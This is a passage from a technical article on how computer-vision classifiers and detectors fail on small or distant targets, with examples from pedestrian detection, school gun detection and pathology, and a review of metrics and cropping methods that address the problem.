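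The system can switch to a larger detector when the current one finds a road user. This works for pedestrians who are already easy to detect, but if the smallest detector misses someone, nothing triggers the switch. *RAMS* estimates that the smallest detector would trigger it in only about 24% of the frames that contain a road user.

Researchers disagree about how much distant pedestrians should count in tests. The most common test set for pedestrian detectors leaves out people below a certain pixel height and people who are mostly hidden. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that tests should concentrate on people close to the car, since missing someone in a distant crowd on the pavement rarely causes an accident. This is reasonable in a city, where a car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in 12 metres and anyone within that distance is large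 in the frame. On a fast road, the detector also needs to find some people who are 50 metres away and under 30 pixels tall. A better test would select pedestrians based on how long the car needs to stop, which depends on its speed.

Several fixed cameras at a crossing can reduce the problem of small targets, because a person far from one camera may be close to another. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a detector for fisheye cameras on traffic-signal poles. Its developers measured how recall varied with the target's area in the model's input, then used that curve to simulate New York crossings 30 to 60 feet wide, where each person's chance of going undetected depended on their size in the image. The curve is more informative than a single recall figure because engineers can apply it to crossings of other widths.

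In the simulation, a second camera on the opposite side raised recall by 10 to 13 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the cameras miss people independently, so that

$$R_{\text{both}} = 1 - (1-R_1)(1-R_2)$$

If two cameras each have a recall of 60% and miss people independently, their combined recall would be 84%. The combined recall could stay as low as 60% if darkness or rain makes both cameras miss the same people.

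### The shooting at Antioch High School

Omnilert's gun-detection software raised no alert for the pistol that a 17-year-old student fired in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025. He killed a 16-year-old classmate, Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded at least one other student and then killed himself. According to NewsChannel 5's *No metal detectors were in place during the shooting*, the software draws a box around a possible firearm and gives a probability, so it is an object detector.

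Ars Technica's *School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm failed to spot weapon* quotes the school district's spokesman, Sean Braisted, as saying the image "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the gun was never visible to the camera and that the system had not failed to recognise it.

Omnilert later told WPLN News, a Nashville radio station, that the school or the district had chosen to run the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria. The company said that camera pointed at a different part of the room from where the student opened fire and that, as far as it knew, he had kept the gun hidden until then.

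The two accounts describe different failures. If the pistol was in view but too far away, it was a small target, and a closer camera or a more detailed image might have helped. If it was outside the camera's view, no detector could have found it, whatever its size. Both accounts could be partly true if the cafeteria camera faced away and another camera recorded the student from a distance.

The case is not clear evidence of a miss caused by small size, because the statements from the district and the company don't give the pistol's distance from any camera, its width in pixels, or the score, if any, that the software gave it. The cafeteria camera did trigger an alert later, when police officers arrived with drawn guns. This suggests that the camera and software were working, but the officers may have stood closer to the camera or in the part of the room that it covered.

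It is also uncertain whether an alert would have changed the outcome. According to the Metro Nashville Police Department, the student fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria. Fraser told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in under a second, a person then checks the image, and an emergency response usually begins within 20 seconds (Musa, in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). The school's two police officers were in another part of the building and arrived just after the student killed himself.

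One of the wounded students, Antonyous Henin, has sued Omnilert, alleging that the company knew or should have known of "significant operational limitations" that could cause missed detections, according to Futurism's *Under the Radar*. Omnilert denies that the software malfunctioned. Since the shooting, the district has added the software to more cameras, which would help under either explanation, and has installed a second detection system in its middle and high schools.

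In October 2025, the same product also raised a false alarm about a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland who had been eating Doritos. He and three friends allege that police officers detained them at gunpoint, although the alert had already been cancelled. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that an alert must reach a set threshold before Omnilert's staff review it. Lowering that threshold might catch more distant guns, but it would also send staff more images of harmless objects such as crisp packets.

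### Resolution, time, cost and rarity

In medicine and driving, small targets are often the ones that are most useful to find. A small tumour may be at an early stage, and a distant pedestrian leaves the car room to brake. Isolated tumour cells are an exception, since they seldom change treatment. The fields differ more in their images and in what happens after a miss:

| | Lymph-node slides | Driving | Gun detection |
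|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels on a small target | about 820 across a cluster of 0.2 mm | 17 to 23 for the height of a child at 50 m | unknown at Antioch |
| Time to decide | minutes per specimen | 0.06 s at 100 km/h, 2.7 s at 50 km/h | seconds |
| Cost of a miss | untreated cancer | a collision | no warning of an attack |
| How common the target is | cancer cells in 31% of the Utrecht specimens | people are common, but rarely in the car's path | extremely rare |

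A pathology program can examine every piece of a slide at full resolution because it has minutes to do so. A car has to process each frame immediately, but it gets more frames as it approaches a pedestrian. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Its chance of finding the pedestrian at least once in ten frames is therefore likely to be lower than the 94% that a recall of 24.2% per frame would give if misses were independent. By the time the pedestrian is large enough in the frame to detect, the car may be too close to stop.

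Rare targets make false alarms harder to limit. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography program on 115,973 British mammograms. The program found 54.1% of cancers, counting those that came to light over the next 39 months, and raised false alarms for 5.7% of women without cancer. Among 1,000 women, about 17 of whom would have cancer based on these figures, the program would find about nine cancers and raise about 56 false alarms, or about six for every cancer found.

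Guns in schools are far rarer than cancers in screening. The Maryland district where the false alarm occurred connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera supplied one frame per second for ten hours a day on 180 school days, the software would check about 45 billion frames a year. Even at one false alarm per billion frames, the district would get about 45 false alarms a year, and probably no alarms for a real gun.

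## What top-1 accuracy hides about small objects

Top-1 accuracy is usually the only figure available for comparing classifiers. It averages over every image in a test, and small targets may appear in only a few of them.

### How the mix of sizes sets the score

Suppose a tester sorts the images by the size of the target. If group g makes up a share w of the images, and the model labels a share a of that group correctly, the overall accuracy is

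$$A = \sum_g w_g\,a_g$$

If 95% of the images in a test have a large target and 5% have a small one, a model that classifies 90% of the large targets and 40% of the small ones correctly has a top-1 accuracy of 87.5%. Small targets contribute only 2 points of that score, so halving the model's accuracy on them would lower it by just one point. On images from a camera where 40% of the targets are small, the original model would get only 70% right with the same accuracy on each size.

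| | Large targets | Small targets | Score with 5% small | Score with 40% small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Model A, small-target accuracy halved | 90% | 20% | 86.5% | 62.0% |
| Model B | 92% | 20% | 88.4% | 63.2% |

An operator who chose by the test score would buy model B, which does almost seven points worse than model A on that camera. With the accuracy for each size group, which the overall score doesn't provide, the operator could have roughly recalculated the score for the camera's mix of sizes. This assumes that accuracy within each group carries over to the new camera, which fog or a dirty lens could prevent.

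The mix of object sizes affects detectors' scores too. Rijlaarsdam's *The relation between object area and accuracy* tested a detector designed for phones on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Its average precision, a score between 0 and 1, was about 0.7 for the largest objects but 0.243 overall, because most objects in COCO are small. The same design scored 0.403 overall after retraining on a collection with larger objects. That collection also had different kinds of objects, so size may not explain the whole difference.

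### Equal errors and rare targets

Top-1 accuracy gives every wrong answer the same weight. Suppose a train uses an image classifier to decide whether to stop for something on the track. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a fox, the train still stops, but if it answers "empty track", the train does not. Top-1 accuracy counts each error as one misclassified image.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a leading model made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. In 298 cases, they decided that the model was right, the answer was unclear or the official label was wrong. They rated 40.7% of the other 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. For example, labelling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle" was a major mistake, while confusing two similar breeds of white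 dog was a minor one.

These ratings measure how obvious a mistake is, not how much harm it could do. For example, mistaking a blurred pedestrian for a postbox is understandable but could lead to someone's death.

Some tests weight errors by their seriousness. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) describes a competition to grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The competition's score, quadratic weighted kappa, penalises each error by the square of the difference between the predicted and true grades. Grading the worst eyes as healthy therefore counts 16 times as much as being one grade off. This works because the grades have a natural order. Labels such as "dog", "bag" and "empty track" don't, so a railway operator would have to set the penalty for each kind of error directly.

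Rare targets also barely affect the score. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 railway frames show a dog, that the dog is small in 20 of them, and that the other 9,950 frames show empty track. A classifier that misses all 20 small dogs loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and a classifier that answers "empty track" every time still scores 99.5%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for each class. The second classifier scores only 50% on it, because its recall is 100% for empty track and 0% for dogs. As André, Heitz and colleagues explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), ordinary accuracy pools all the images, while balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight. But balanced accuracy doesn't separate targets by size. A classifier that finds the 30 large dogs, misses the 20 small ones and makes no other errors scores 80%. It would score the same if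 the 20 missed dogs were of mixed sizes.

### Pictures with several right answers

When each picture has only one official label, top-1 accuracy can count a correct prediction as wrong. For example, if a street photograph shows a van and a woman but its official label is "van", a prediction of "pedestrian" counts as an error. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) concludes that top-1 accuracy often underestimates model performance for this reason.

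Multi-label scoring gives each picture a set of acceptable labels, L, and counts the model's top answer, p, as correct if it is in the set:

$$A_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\,p_i \in L_i\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) uses this rule to calculate its ReaL accuracy.

Under this rule, "pedestrian", the small target, is a correct answer for the street photograph, but so is "van". A model could therefore answer "van" for a thousand such photographs and score 100% without ever reporting a pedestrian.

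A stricter metric would also check the model's second and third answers. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that these are right much less often than the first, but that models with better first answers also have better later ones. It therefore recommends scoring only the first. That is reasonable for ranking models on ImageNet, but a safety test has to measure recall for one particular label, which is how often the model gives that label when the object is present.

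### Relabelling ImageNet

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers usually use to report top-1 accuracy. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around objects from the 1,000 classes, with suggestions from AI models, and revised the class definitions as problems came up. The result, ReImageNet, appeared in August 2026, while a second round of checks was still under way.

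| New labels | Pictures | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 31,448 (62.9%) | 2,763 |
| Several labels | 16,666 (33.3%) | 1,387 |
| No object from the 1,000 classes | 1,886 (3.8%) | 1,886 |
| Total | 50,000 | 6,036 (about 12%) |

When an answer matching any of a picture's new labels counted as correct, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed almost unchanged at 91.4%. These figures exclude pictures with no listed object.

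For the pictures with several labels, Volkov and colleagues also checked which object the model's single answer matched:

| Object that the answer matched | GPT-5.4 | SigLIP 2 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 51.2% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Second largest | 26.5% | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| Third largest | 16.8% | 18.8% | 20.0% |
| Fifth largest | 7.7% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Any labelled object | 77.2% | 87.7% | 91.1% |

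The models strongly favoured larger objects, but the table doesn't show that they failed to recognise the smaller ones, because one answer can usually match only one object. A model that recognised all five labelled objects in an image and named one at random would match each of them only 20% of the time.

Testing the objects separately avoids this limit. The researchers cut out every box, which gave 96,051 crops with an average area of 33% of the original picture, and asked models to label them. They scored the results in several ways:

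| Test | Gemma 4 | SigLIP 2 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 75.4% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Crop of the largest object | 69.8% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| At least one crop per picture correct | 81.7% | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Every crop counted separately | 59.7% | 71.4% | 58.0% |
| Expanded crops | 65.8% | 78.9% | 77.8% |

In roughly one picture in ten, a model mislabelled the largest object but recognised another one, so its whole-picture score may depend on which object it names.

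EVA-02 lost 33 points when every crop counted, twice as many as Gemma 4 did, a Google model that answers questions about pictures. Volkov and colleagues suggest that EVA-02 lost more because it was trained on whole pictures, while Gemma 4 was trained on more varied ones. Small size is only one possible reason for the drop, since a tight crop also removes the scene and a crowded picture contributes many crops to the total.

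For the last row, the researchers enlarged each crop until it was about to touch another box. This restored some of the scene, and accuracy rose. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because they had to leave out objects whose boxes overlapped. Only 38,628 crops remained, and these covered 82% of the picture on average, so many probably came from simple pictures with a single object.

### Objects too small to label

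The annotators first labelled every object they could find. Some were only a few dozen pixels across, such as the wheel of a distant minivan in a picture of a hot-air balloon. Annotators could identify these only by zooming in and guessing from the context, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. Volkov and colleagues therefore changed the rule to cover only objects that people notice as soon as they see the picture.

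Under the new rule, annotators could also mark an object as dominant if it stood out immediately, whatever its size. They marked a small hockey puck as dominant but not a doormat that filled most of its picture.

The rule makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes ReImageNet a poor test of small targets. If a distant dog has no label, a model loses nothing by missing it and may even lose a point for naming it correctly. Recall by size calculated from these boxes would probably be too high, because the small objects that people notice at once are likely to be the easier ones.

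Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of pictures had several labels, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier projects. They attribute the higher share to the exhaustive labelling at the start of their project.

Labelling a railway operator's frames is easier than labelling ImageNet, because annotators look for a few hazards instead of a thousand classes. They can also examine each frame at full resolution and check the frames before and after it. It is even better to establish the label without relying on the image, for example by placing a dummy dog at a measured distance. CAMELYON16 similarly used a special stain to confirm small metastases. With labels like these, the test can include targets that nobody can see in the image. Results for those targets can be reported separately, so that the camera's limits aren't counted as the model's errors.

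### The case for top-1 accuracy

Despite these faults, top-1 accuracy is a good guide to how serious a model's errors are on ImageNet. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analysed the mistakes of 962 models. Its software first removes apparent errors that are actually correct, such as naming another object in the picture. It then checks whether each remaining error can be explained by confusion between similar classes, an object that isn't on ImageNet's list, an unusual example of a class, or a misleading association. It counts errors with none of these explanations as severe failures.

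The share of errors that were severe fell as top-1 accuracy rose. For man-made objects, it fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed 80%. When the software found an explanation for an error, its category matched the human experts' 73.1% of the time.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that models with higher top-1 accuracy also tend to do better on small objects, so top-1 accuracy is a reasonable first filter for an operator who has no other results.

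The categories used by Peychev and colleagues don't count two common ways of missing a small target as severe failures. If a model labels an image "van" when the target is a pedestrian, the software counts no error, because both are in the picture. If the label is for something that often appears alongside the target but is absent here, the software attributes the error to a misleading association and doesn't classify it as severe. The share of severe failures can therefore fall while a model still misses many small targets.

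Gains in top-1 accuracy on ImageNet may also not carry over to other kinds of images. Fang and colleagues retrained 19 ImageNet models, with top-1 accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six practical tasks. Among the models above 70%, an extra ten points on ImageNet went with only 1.1 more points on wildlife camera pictures and 2.9 on microscope images of proteins. On the other four tasks, including grading eye disease and detecting skin cancer, the gain was half a point or less.

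On the eye task, other changes mattered more. With more training data, more varied image alterations and a 512-pixel input, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.896, slightly above the 0.890 of a much deeper network with the same changes. The study didn't separate the results by target size, so it can't show how top-1 accuracy relates to small targets in these tasks. But it shows that a few extra points of ImageNet accuracy are weak evidence of how well a classifier will work on images from a new camera.

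Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that applying their method to a new dataset would take a lot of manual work, because it requires several labels per picture and groups of similar classes. A railway operator could probably learn more by spending that time measuring recall for distant dogs.

### Recall by size and how many images it takes

Recall by size is the share of targets that the system reports, calculated separately for each size range. Each figure needs a confidence interval because the range with the smallest targets often contains few images.

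Suppose the test of model A used 1,000 images. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The intervals below use the Wilson method:

| Group | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 875 of 1,000 | 87.5% | 85.3–89.4% |
| Large targets | 855 of 950 | 90% | 87.9–91.7% |
| Small targets | 20 of 50 | 40% | 27.6–53.8% |

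The overall score is accurate to within about two points, but the true accuracy for small targets could be below 30% or above 50%.

André and colleagues studied confidence intervals for 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks. A typical classifier needed about 250 images for an interval 10 percentage points wide. With ten images, the interval was about 50 points wide. For accuracy measured on fewer than about 25 images, the Wilson method was the most reliable, while the simplest textbook formula did poorly. At a recall of 40%, 250 images give an interval of 34% to 46%, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 370. To measure recall with similar precision in each of five size ranges, a tester therefore needs well over a thousand images with targets, spread evenly across the ranges.

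Perfect results need the same caution. Suppose a system finds the target in all 300 small-target images. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier misses none of 300 small targets, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 images without a miss. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies it to subgroups such as age groups, which are comparable to ranges of object size here.

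The images must also be independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second gives 300 pictures of one dog, which is much closer to one observation than to 300. A useful test needs different dogs, places, weather and times of day. If 20 in every 10,000 railway frames show a small dog, finding 300 of them would require about 150,000 frames, so staged scenes may be the only practical way to get enough.

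### False alarms and the cost of each error

Recall by target size isn't enough to judge a system, because one that raises an alert on every image finds every target. A report should also give the false-alarm rate at the same alert threshold. Images without a target have no target size, so one false-alarm rate can accompany all the recall figures, though it helps to give separate rates for day and night or for rain and clear weather.

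Two detectors from *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* show why both numbers matter. The study tested small and large versions of a detector called YOLOv8 on heat-camera video of drones. The small version missed 41.9% of the drones, and 36.7% of its detections were false. The large version missed 53.7%, but only 3.0% of its detections were false. For every 1,000 drones, this works out as follows:

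| | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed drones | 419 | 537 |
| False detections | 337 | 14 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 756 | 551 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 and a false detection 1 | 4,527 | 5,384 |

The large version is better when a miss and a false detection are equally harmful, but the small version is better once a miss is more than about 2.7 times as harmful. Both results depend on the threshold, which was the same for both detectors. A lower threshold might let the large version find more drones while still producing fewer false detections than the small version. A fair comparison would choose the best threshold for each detector, given how harmful each error is.

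Costs can also vary with size. If π is the share of images with a target, R the recall for each size group and F the false-alarm rate, the average cost per image is

$$C = \pi \sum_g w_g\,c_g\,(1-R_g) + (1-\pi)\,c_F\,F$$

Here w is each size group's share of the targets at the site where the system will run, rather than in the test. The harm from a miss is c for each size group, and the harm from a false alarm is c_F. Missing a pedestrian 300 metres away may do little harm if the car gets many more chances to see them, but missing one 50 metres away on a fast road may be fatal, even though that pedestrian is larger in the image.

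The weights given to each type of error are judgements, so a report should show the result for several values. It should also give the underlying recall and false-alarm figures, because another operator may weigh the errors differently.

### The small-object score for detectors

Researchers who build detectors already report a separate average precision (AP) for small objects, usually written AP-small. To calculate it, they rank the detector's boxes from highest to lowest confidence score and go down the list, recording the precision at each correct box. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct.

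Suppose an image set has four small objects and the detector draws five boxes, which in order are right, wrong, right, right and wrong. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 2/3 and 3/4. The object that the detector never found adds 0, so in its simplest form the average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{4} + 0}{4} \approx 0.60$$

The main COCO score averages results over ten thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one, from 0.50 to 0.95. COCO classes objects as small up to 32 × 32 pixels, medium up to 96 × 96, and large above that. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists separate precision and recall scores for each group.

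AP-small is more informative than a single overall score, but it combines misses, false detections and badly placed boxes. Overlap rules penalise small objects heavily, as ImageNet's organisers found, and COCO's stricter rules penalise them even more. In an example from *ApneaEye* (2026), a heat-camera study of breathing during sleep, moving a 9 × 6 pixel box by one pixel diagonally reduces the overlap to 0.59, so the box passes only two of COCO's ten rules. A box ten times as wide and high would pass nine after the same shift. A one-pixel error doesn't matter for an alarm that only has to report a dog somewhere on the track.

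Average precision can also look good while a detector misses most of its targets. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* reports both figures for the large version of YOLOv8, counting a box as correct for the precision score if its overlap was at least 0.25:

| Drone's area in pixels | Average precision | Missed at the threshold used |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 × 8 | 0.675 | 70.5% |
| 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 | 0.808 | 45.2% |
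| 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 | 0.848 | 34.3% |
| 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 | 0.553 | 69.0% |

To reach an average precision of 0.675, the detector must have drawn boxes around at least about two thirds of the tiniest drones. In use, it reported fewer than a third of them, which is the figure an operator needs. Many of the boxes must therefore have scored below the threshold.

COCO's small group would combine the first three rows, although the miss rate in the first row is twice that in the third. The fourth row shows that larger objects are not always easier to detect. The study suggests that the detector did poorly on medium-sized drones because they made up 1% or less of the labelled examples.

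Other fields have added finer size groups. *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025) reports separate scores for "very tiny" and "tiny" objects. Nikouei and colleagues describe a similar score for TinyPerson, a collection of pictures with distant people. But the names don't have fixed meanings. According to *Boundary and Position Information Mining for Aerial Small Object Detection*, "small" means 20 to 32 pixels in TinyPerson but 10 to 50 in DOTA, a collection of aerial photographs. Small-object scores on the two sets therefore cover different size ranges.

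A fixed pixel limit also gives different results before and after resizing. Under COCO's rule, the woman at the kerb is a large object in the original photograph but a small one in a 224 × 224 input.

Rijlaarsdam proposes replacing the three size groups with a curve of average precision against object size. In the COCO test, the curve rose steeply up to an area of about 50,000 pixels (a square 224 pixels wide). COCO's large group starts at less than a fifth of that area, so it combines object sizes with very different average precision. For an alarm, a more useful curve would plot recall against the number of pixels the target covers in the model's input, alongside the false-alarm rate and the number of test targets in each size range.

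## Cropping, zooming and higher resolution

If a railway system misses most distant dogs, its operator can try cropping the camera image around a dog or using a larger input for the whole frame. Cropping increases both the number of pixels on the dog and the dog's share of the model's input, while a larger input increases only the number of pixels. But a crop helps only if it contains the dog, so the system has to find the dog first.

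### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, measured how much accuracy the right crop could add. They resized each picture to 36 scales, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and took a 224 × 224 pixel crop at nine positions for each scale. This gave 324 zoomed-in and zoomed-out versions of every picture. They counted a picture as correctly classified if the network labelled at least one version correctly.

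| Network | Standard crop | Any of 36 selected crops | Any of 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.16% | 85.19% | 90.03% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 94.46% | 96.78% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 94.19% | 96.78% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

A deployed system could not reach 96.78% this way, because picking the right crop requires the correct label. Even 324 different random guesses among 1,000 labels would include the correct one 32.4% of the time. A network does better than random guessing because its wrong labels tend to resemble the correct one, which has little to do with zooming. If it gives similar scores to two breeds of terrier, one of them correct, small changes to the crop will probably produce both labels, and the image will count as correct.

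The experiment still shows that poor framing causes many errors. ResNet-50 reached 94.46% accuracy with the 36 most useful crops, compared with 3.6% for random guessing. However, the researchers needed the correct labels to select those crops. Zooming in helped more than zooming out.

Taesiri and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't need the correct label. It takes 16 random close-ups of a picture, adjusts the network to make its average prediction for them more confident, and labels the original picture with the adjusted network. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 77.50%, a gain of 1.37 points out of the 21 that the best crop could add.

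The researchers then built a test, also called ImageNet-Hard, from 10,980 pictures that CLIP had mislabelled in all 324 versions. The best classifier they tried, which takes 800-pixel inputs, scored 39.00%. Classifiers trained on ImageNet with 224-pixel inputs scored 18.52% or less. The 800-pixel model was also much larger, so its input size may not explain the whole difference. Many of its errors involved abstract pictures or objects in unusual poses, which a closer view doesn't fix. The researchers also estimate that 14.7% of the test's labels are wrong.

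### Guided Cropping

Guided Cropping, the method that Saranrittichai and colleagues designed for CLIP, uses a detector to choose the crop:

1. CLIP labels the whole picture, and the software keeps the five highest-scoring labels.
2. OWL-ViT, a detector that can search for any written label, looks for each of the five in turn and returns its best box for each.
3. The software keeps the box with the highest score, as a square, and adds a margin.
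4. CLIP scores the same five labels on the crop, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer.

If the box is b pixels wide and the picture is a square w pixels wide, the width of the crop is

$$b + \alpha(w-b)$$

where α is 0 for the tightest crop and 1 for the whole picture. The researchers mostly used 0.2. Suppose the dog on the track is in the central 1,080 × 1,080 pixels of the frame. Its box is 60 pixels wide, so the crop is 60 + 0.2 × 1,020 = 264 pixels wide. After the software shrinks the crop to 224 pixels, the dog is 51 pixels wide and fills 5.2% of the input. Shrinking the whole square would have left it 12 pixels wide, at 0.3%. The software has to crop the original camera image for this to work, because the shrunken copy has already lost the detail.

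A second version makes 11 crops with margins from 0 to 1 and averages CLIP's scores for them. The area around the target appears in more of these crops than distant scenery does, so it has more influence on the result. Averaging also reduces the effect of small changes in cropping, which can alter CLIP's top label. When the researchers made ten random crops of each picture, all at least 90% of its original width, the top label changed at least once for about 40% of the pictures.

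For targets that fill at most 20% of the picture, the two versions gave these results:

| CLIP model | Whole picture | One crop | 11 crops averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 52.83% | 55.18% | 56.00% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.75% | 58.65% | 59.81% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.78% | 66.02% | 66.92% |

The largest model gained 2.1 points on the 2,334 pictures with small targets, which means it classified about 50 more of them correctly. Without the modification, it had scored about 13 points lower on these pictures than on those with larger targets, so most of that gap remained. Across pictures with targets of all sizes, the gain was about half a point.

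Very tight crops, with α at 0.1 or below, lowered accuracy. Saranrittichai and colleagues suggest that the model needs to see the object's outline clearly. Even a wider crop can exclude useful context. In one picture of a tiny space shuttle, the ground far below helps distinguish the shuttle from a missile, and Guided Cropping changed the classifier's answer from correct to wrong.

The method also can't correct a misclassified picture if the right label isn't among CLIP's top five. For ViT-B/32, the right label is missing from the top five in about 12% of all test pictures, and probably more often when the target is small. If CLIP's top five labels for the street photograph are "street", "van", "shopfront", "bicycle" and "traffic light", the detector never looks for a pedestrian. A system with five labels or fewer doesn't have this problem.

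The detector, OWL-ViT, can't simply replace CLIP. It drew reasonable boxes, but as a classifier it was right only 20.34% of the time because it confused similar classes, such as a tiger shark and a snoek, another long fish.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels benefited less consistently. On small targets, one crop raised the accuracy of a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches by 2.5 points, but changed the accuracy of two models with 16-pixel patches by less than half a point. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers having learned to use the scene as a clue, which works on test pictures from the same source. Smaller patches may also have left less for the crop to improve.

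### Choosing between the crop and the whole picture

*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) presents RCOR, a method whose crops don't depend on the classifier's first labels. Its detector is class-agnostic, meaning it looks for anything resembling a distinct object, and it gives each box an objectness score, w. RCOR keeps the highest-scoring box and any others above 0.2, and the classifier gives each crop a label with confidence p.

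RCOR picks the crop with the largest product of w and p. Confidence alone would be a poor guide, because a classifier can be confident about a crop that shows only part of an object. RCOR then compares the chosen crop, k, with the whole picture. If w₁ is the highest objectness score of any box and p_F is the classifier's confidence for the whole picture, the crop's label becomes the answer when

$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_F$$

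Otherwise, RCOR keeps the label for the whole picture. With invented numbers, the street photograph might give:

| View | Label | Objectness | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of the van | van | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Crop of the woman | pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Whole picture | street | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

RCOR would output "van". Even with a confidence of 1, the crop of the woman would score only 0.30. The rule reduces the influence of the background but still selects only one object, which favors a conspicuous van. A safety system could instead raise an alert if the classifier labels any of these crops "pedestrian", which would detect more pedestrians but also raise more false alarms.

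Janouskova and colleagues tested RCOR with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and with SigLIP 2. The table gives accuracy without any extra training:

| Test pictures | ConvNeXt, whole | ConvNeXt, crop | ConvNeXt, RCOR | SigLIP 2, whole | SigLIP 2, crop | SigLIP 2, RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
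| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| ObjectNet, household objects in unusual positions | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |

On ordinary pictures, RCOR recovers the accuracy that cropping alone loses and adds a little more, partly because combining two predictions tends to help anyway. Its gains are larger on unusual pictures, especially for ConvNeXt. With CLIP ViT-B/32, RCOR added 9.6 points on ImageNet-A and Guided Cropping added 2.6, though the two tests used different label wording. The results aren't broken down by target size, so they are better evidence about misleading backgrounds than about small objects.

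The ObjectNet gain should also be interpreted with care, because a plain centre crop, which uses no detector, raised ConvNeXt to 37.5%, almost as high as RCOR. People took the ObjectNet photographs with phones, usually with the object near the middle of a long frame, and Taesiri and colleagues found a strong centre bias in them. On ImageNet-A, a centre crop reached only 13.8%, so finding the object mattered more there.

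In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) drew boxes by hand around the target object in 18,574 pictures from the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, then ran six networks on the boxed areas and on the whole pictures. Accuracy was around 20 to 30 percentage points higher on the boxed areas. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Accuracy was still well below the level on ImageNet, because a box doesn't correct for an odd angle, poor light or a hand covering half the object.

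Cropping can do harm when an automatic detector chooses the wrong object. On a set of ImageNet pictures whose objects are closely tied to their surroundings, cropping alone lowered SigLIP 2's score by 17 points, and RCOR still scored 1.3 points lower than using the whole picture. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) tested an earlier version of the method on ImageNet, using the true label to find the box. That test shows what better detection might achieve, but a working system doesn't have the true label.

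### Crops from wildlife cameras

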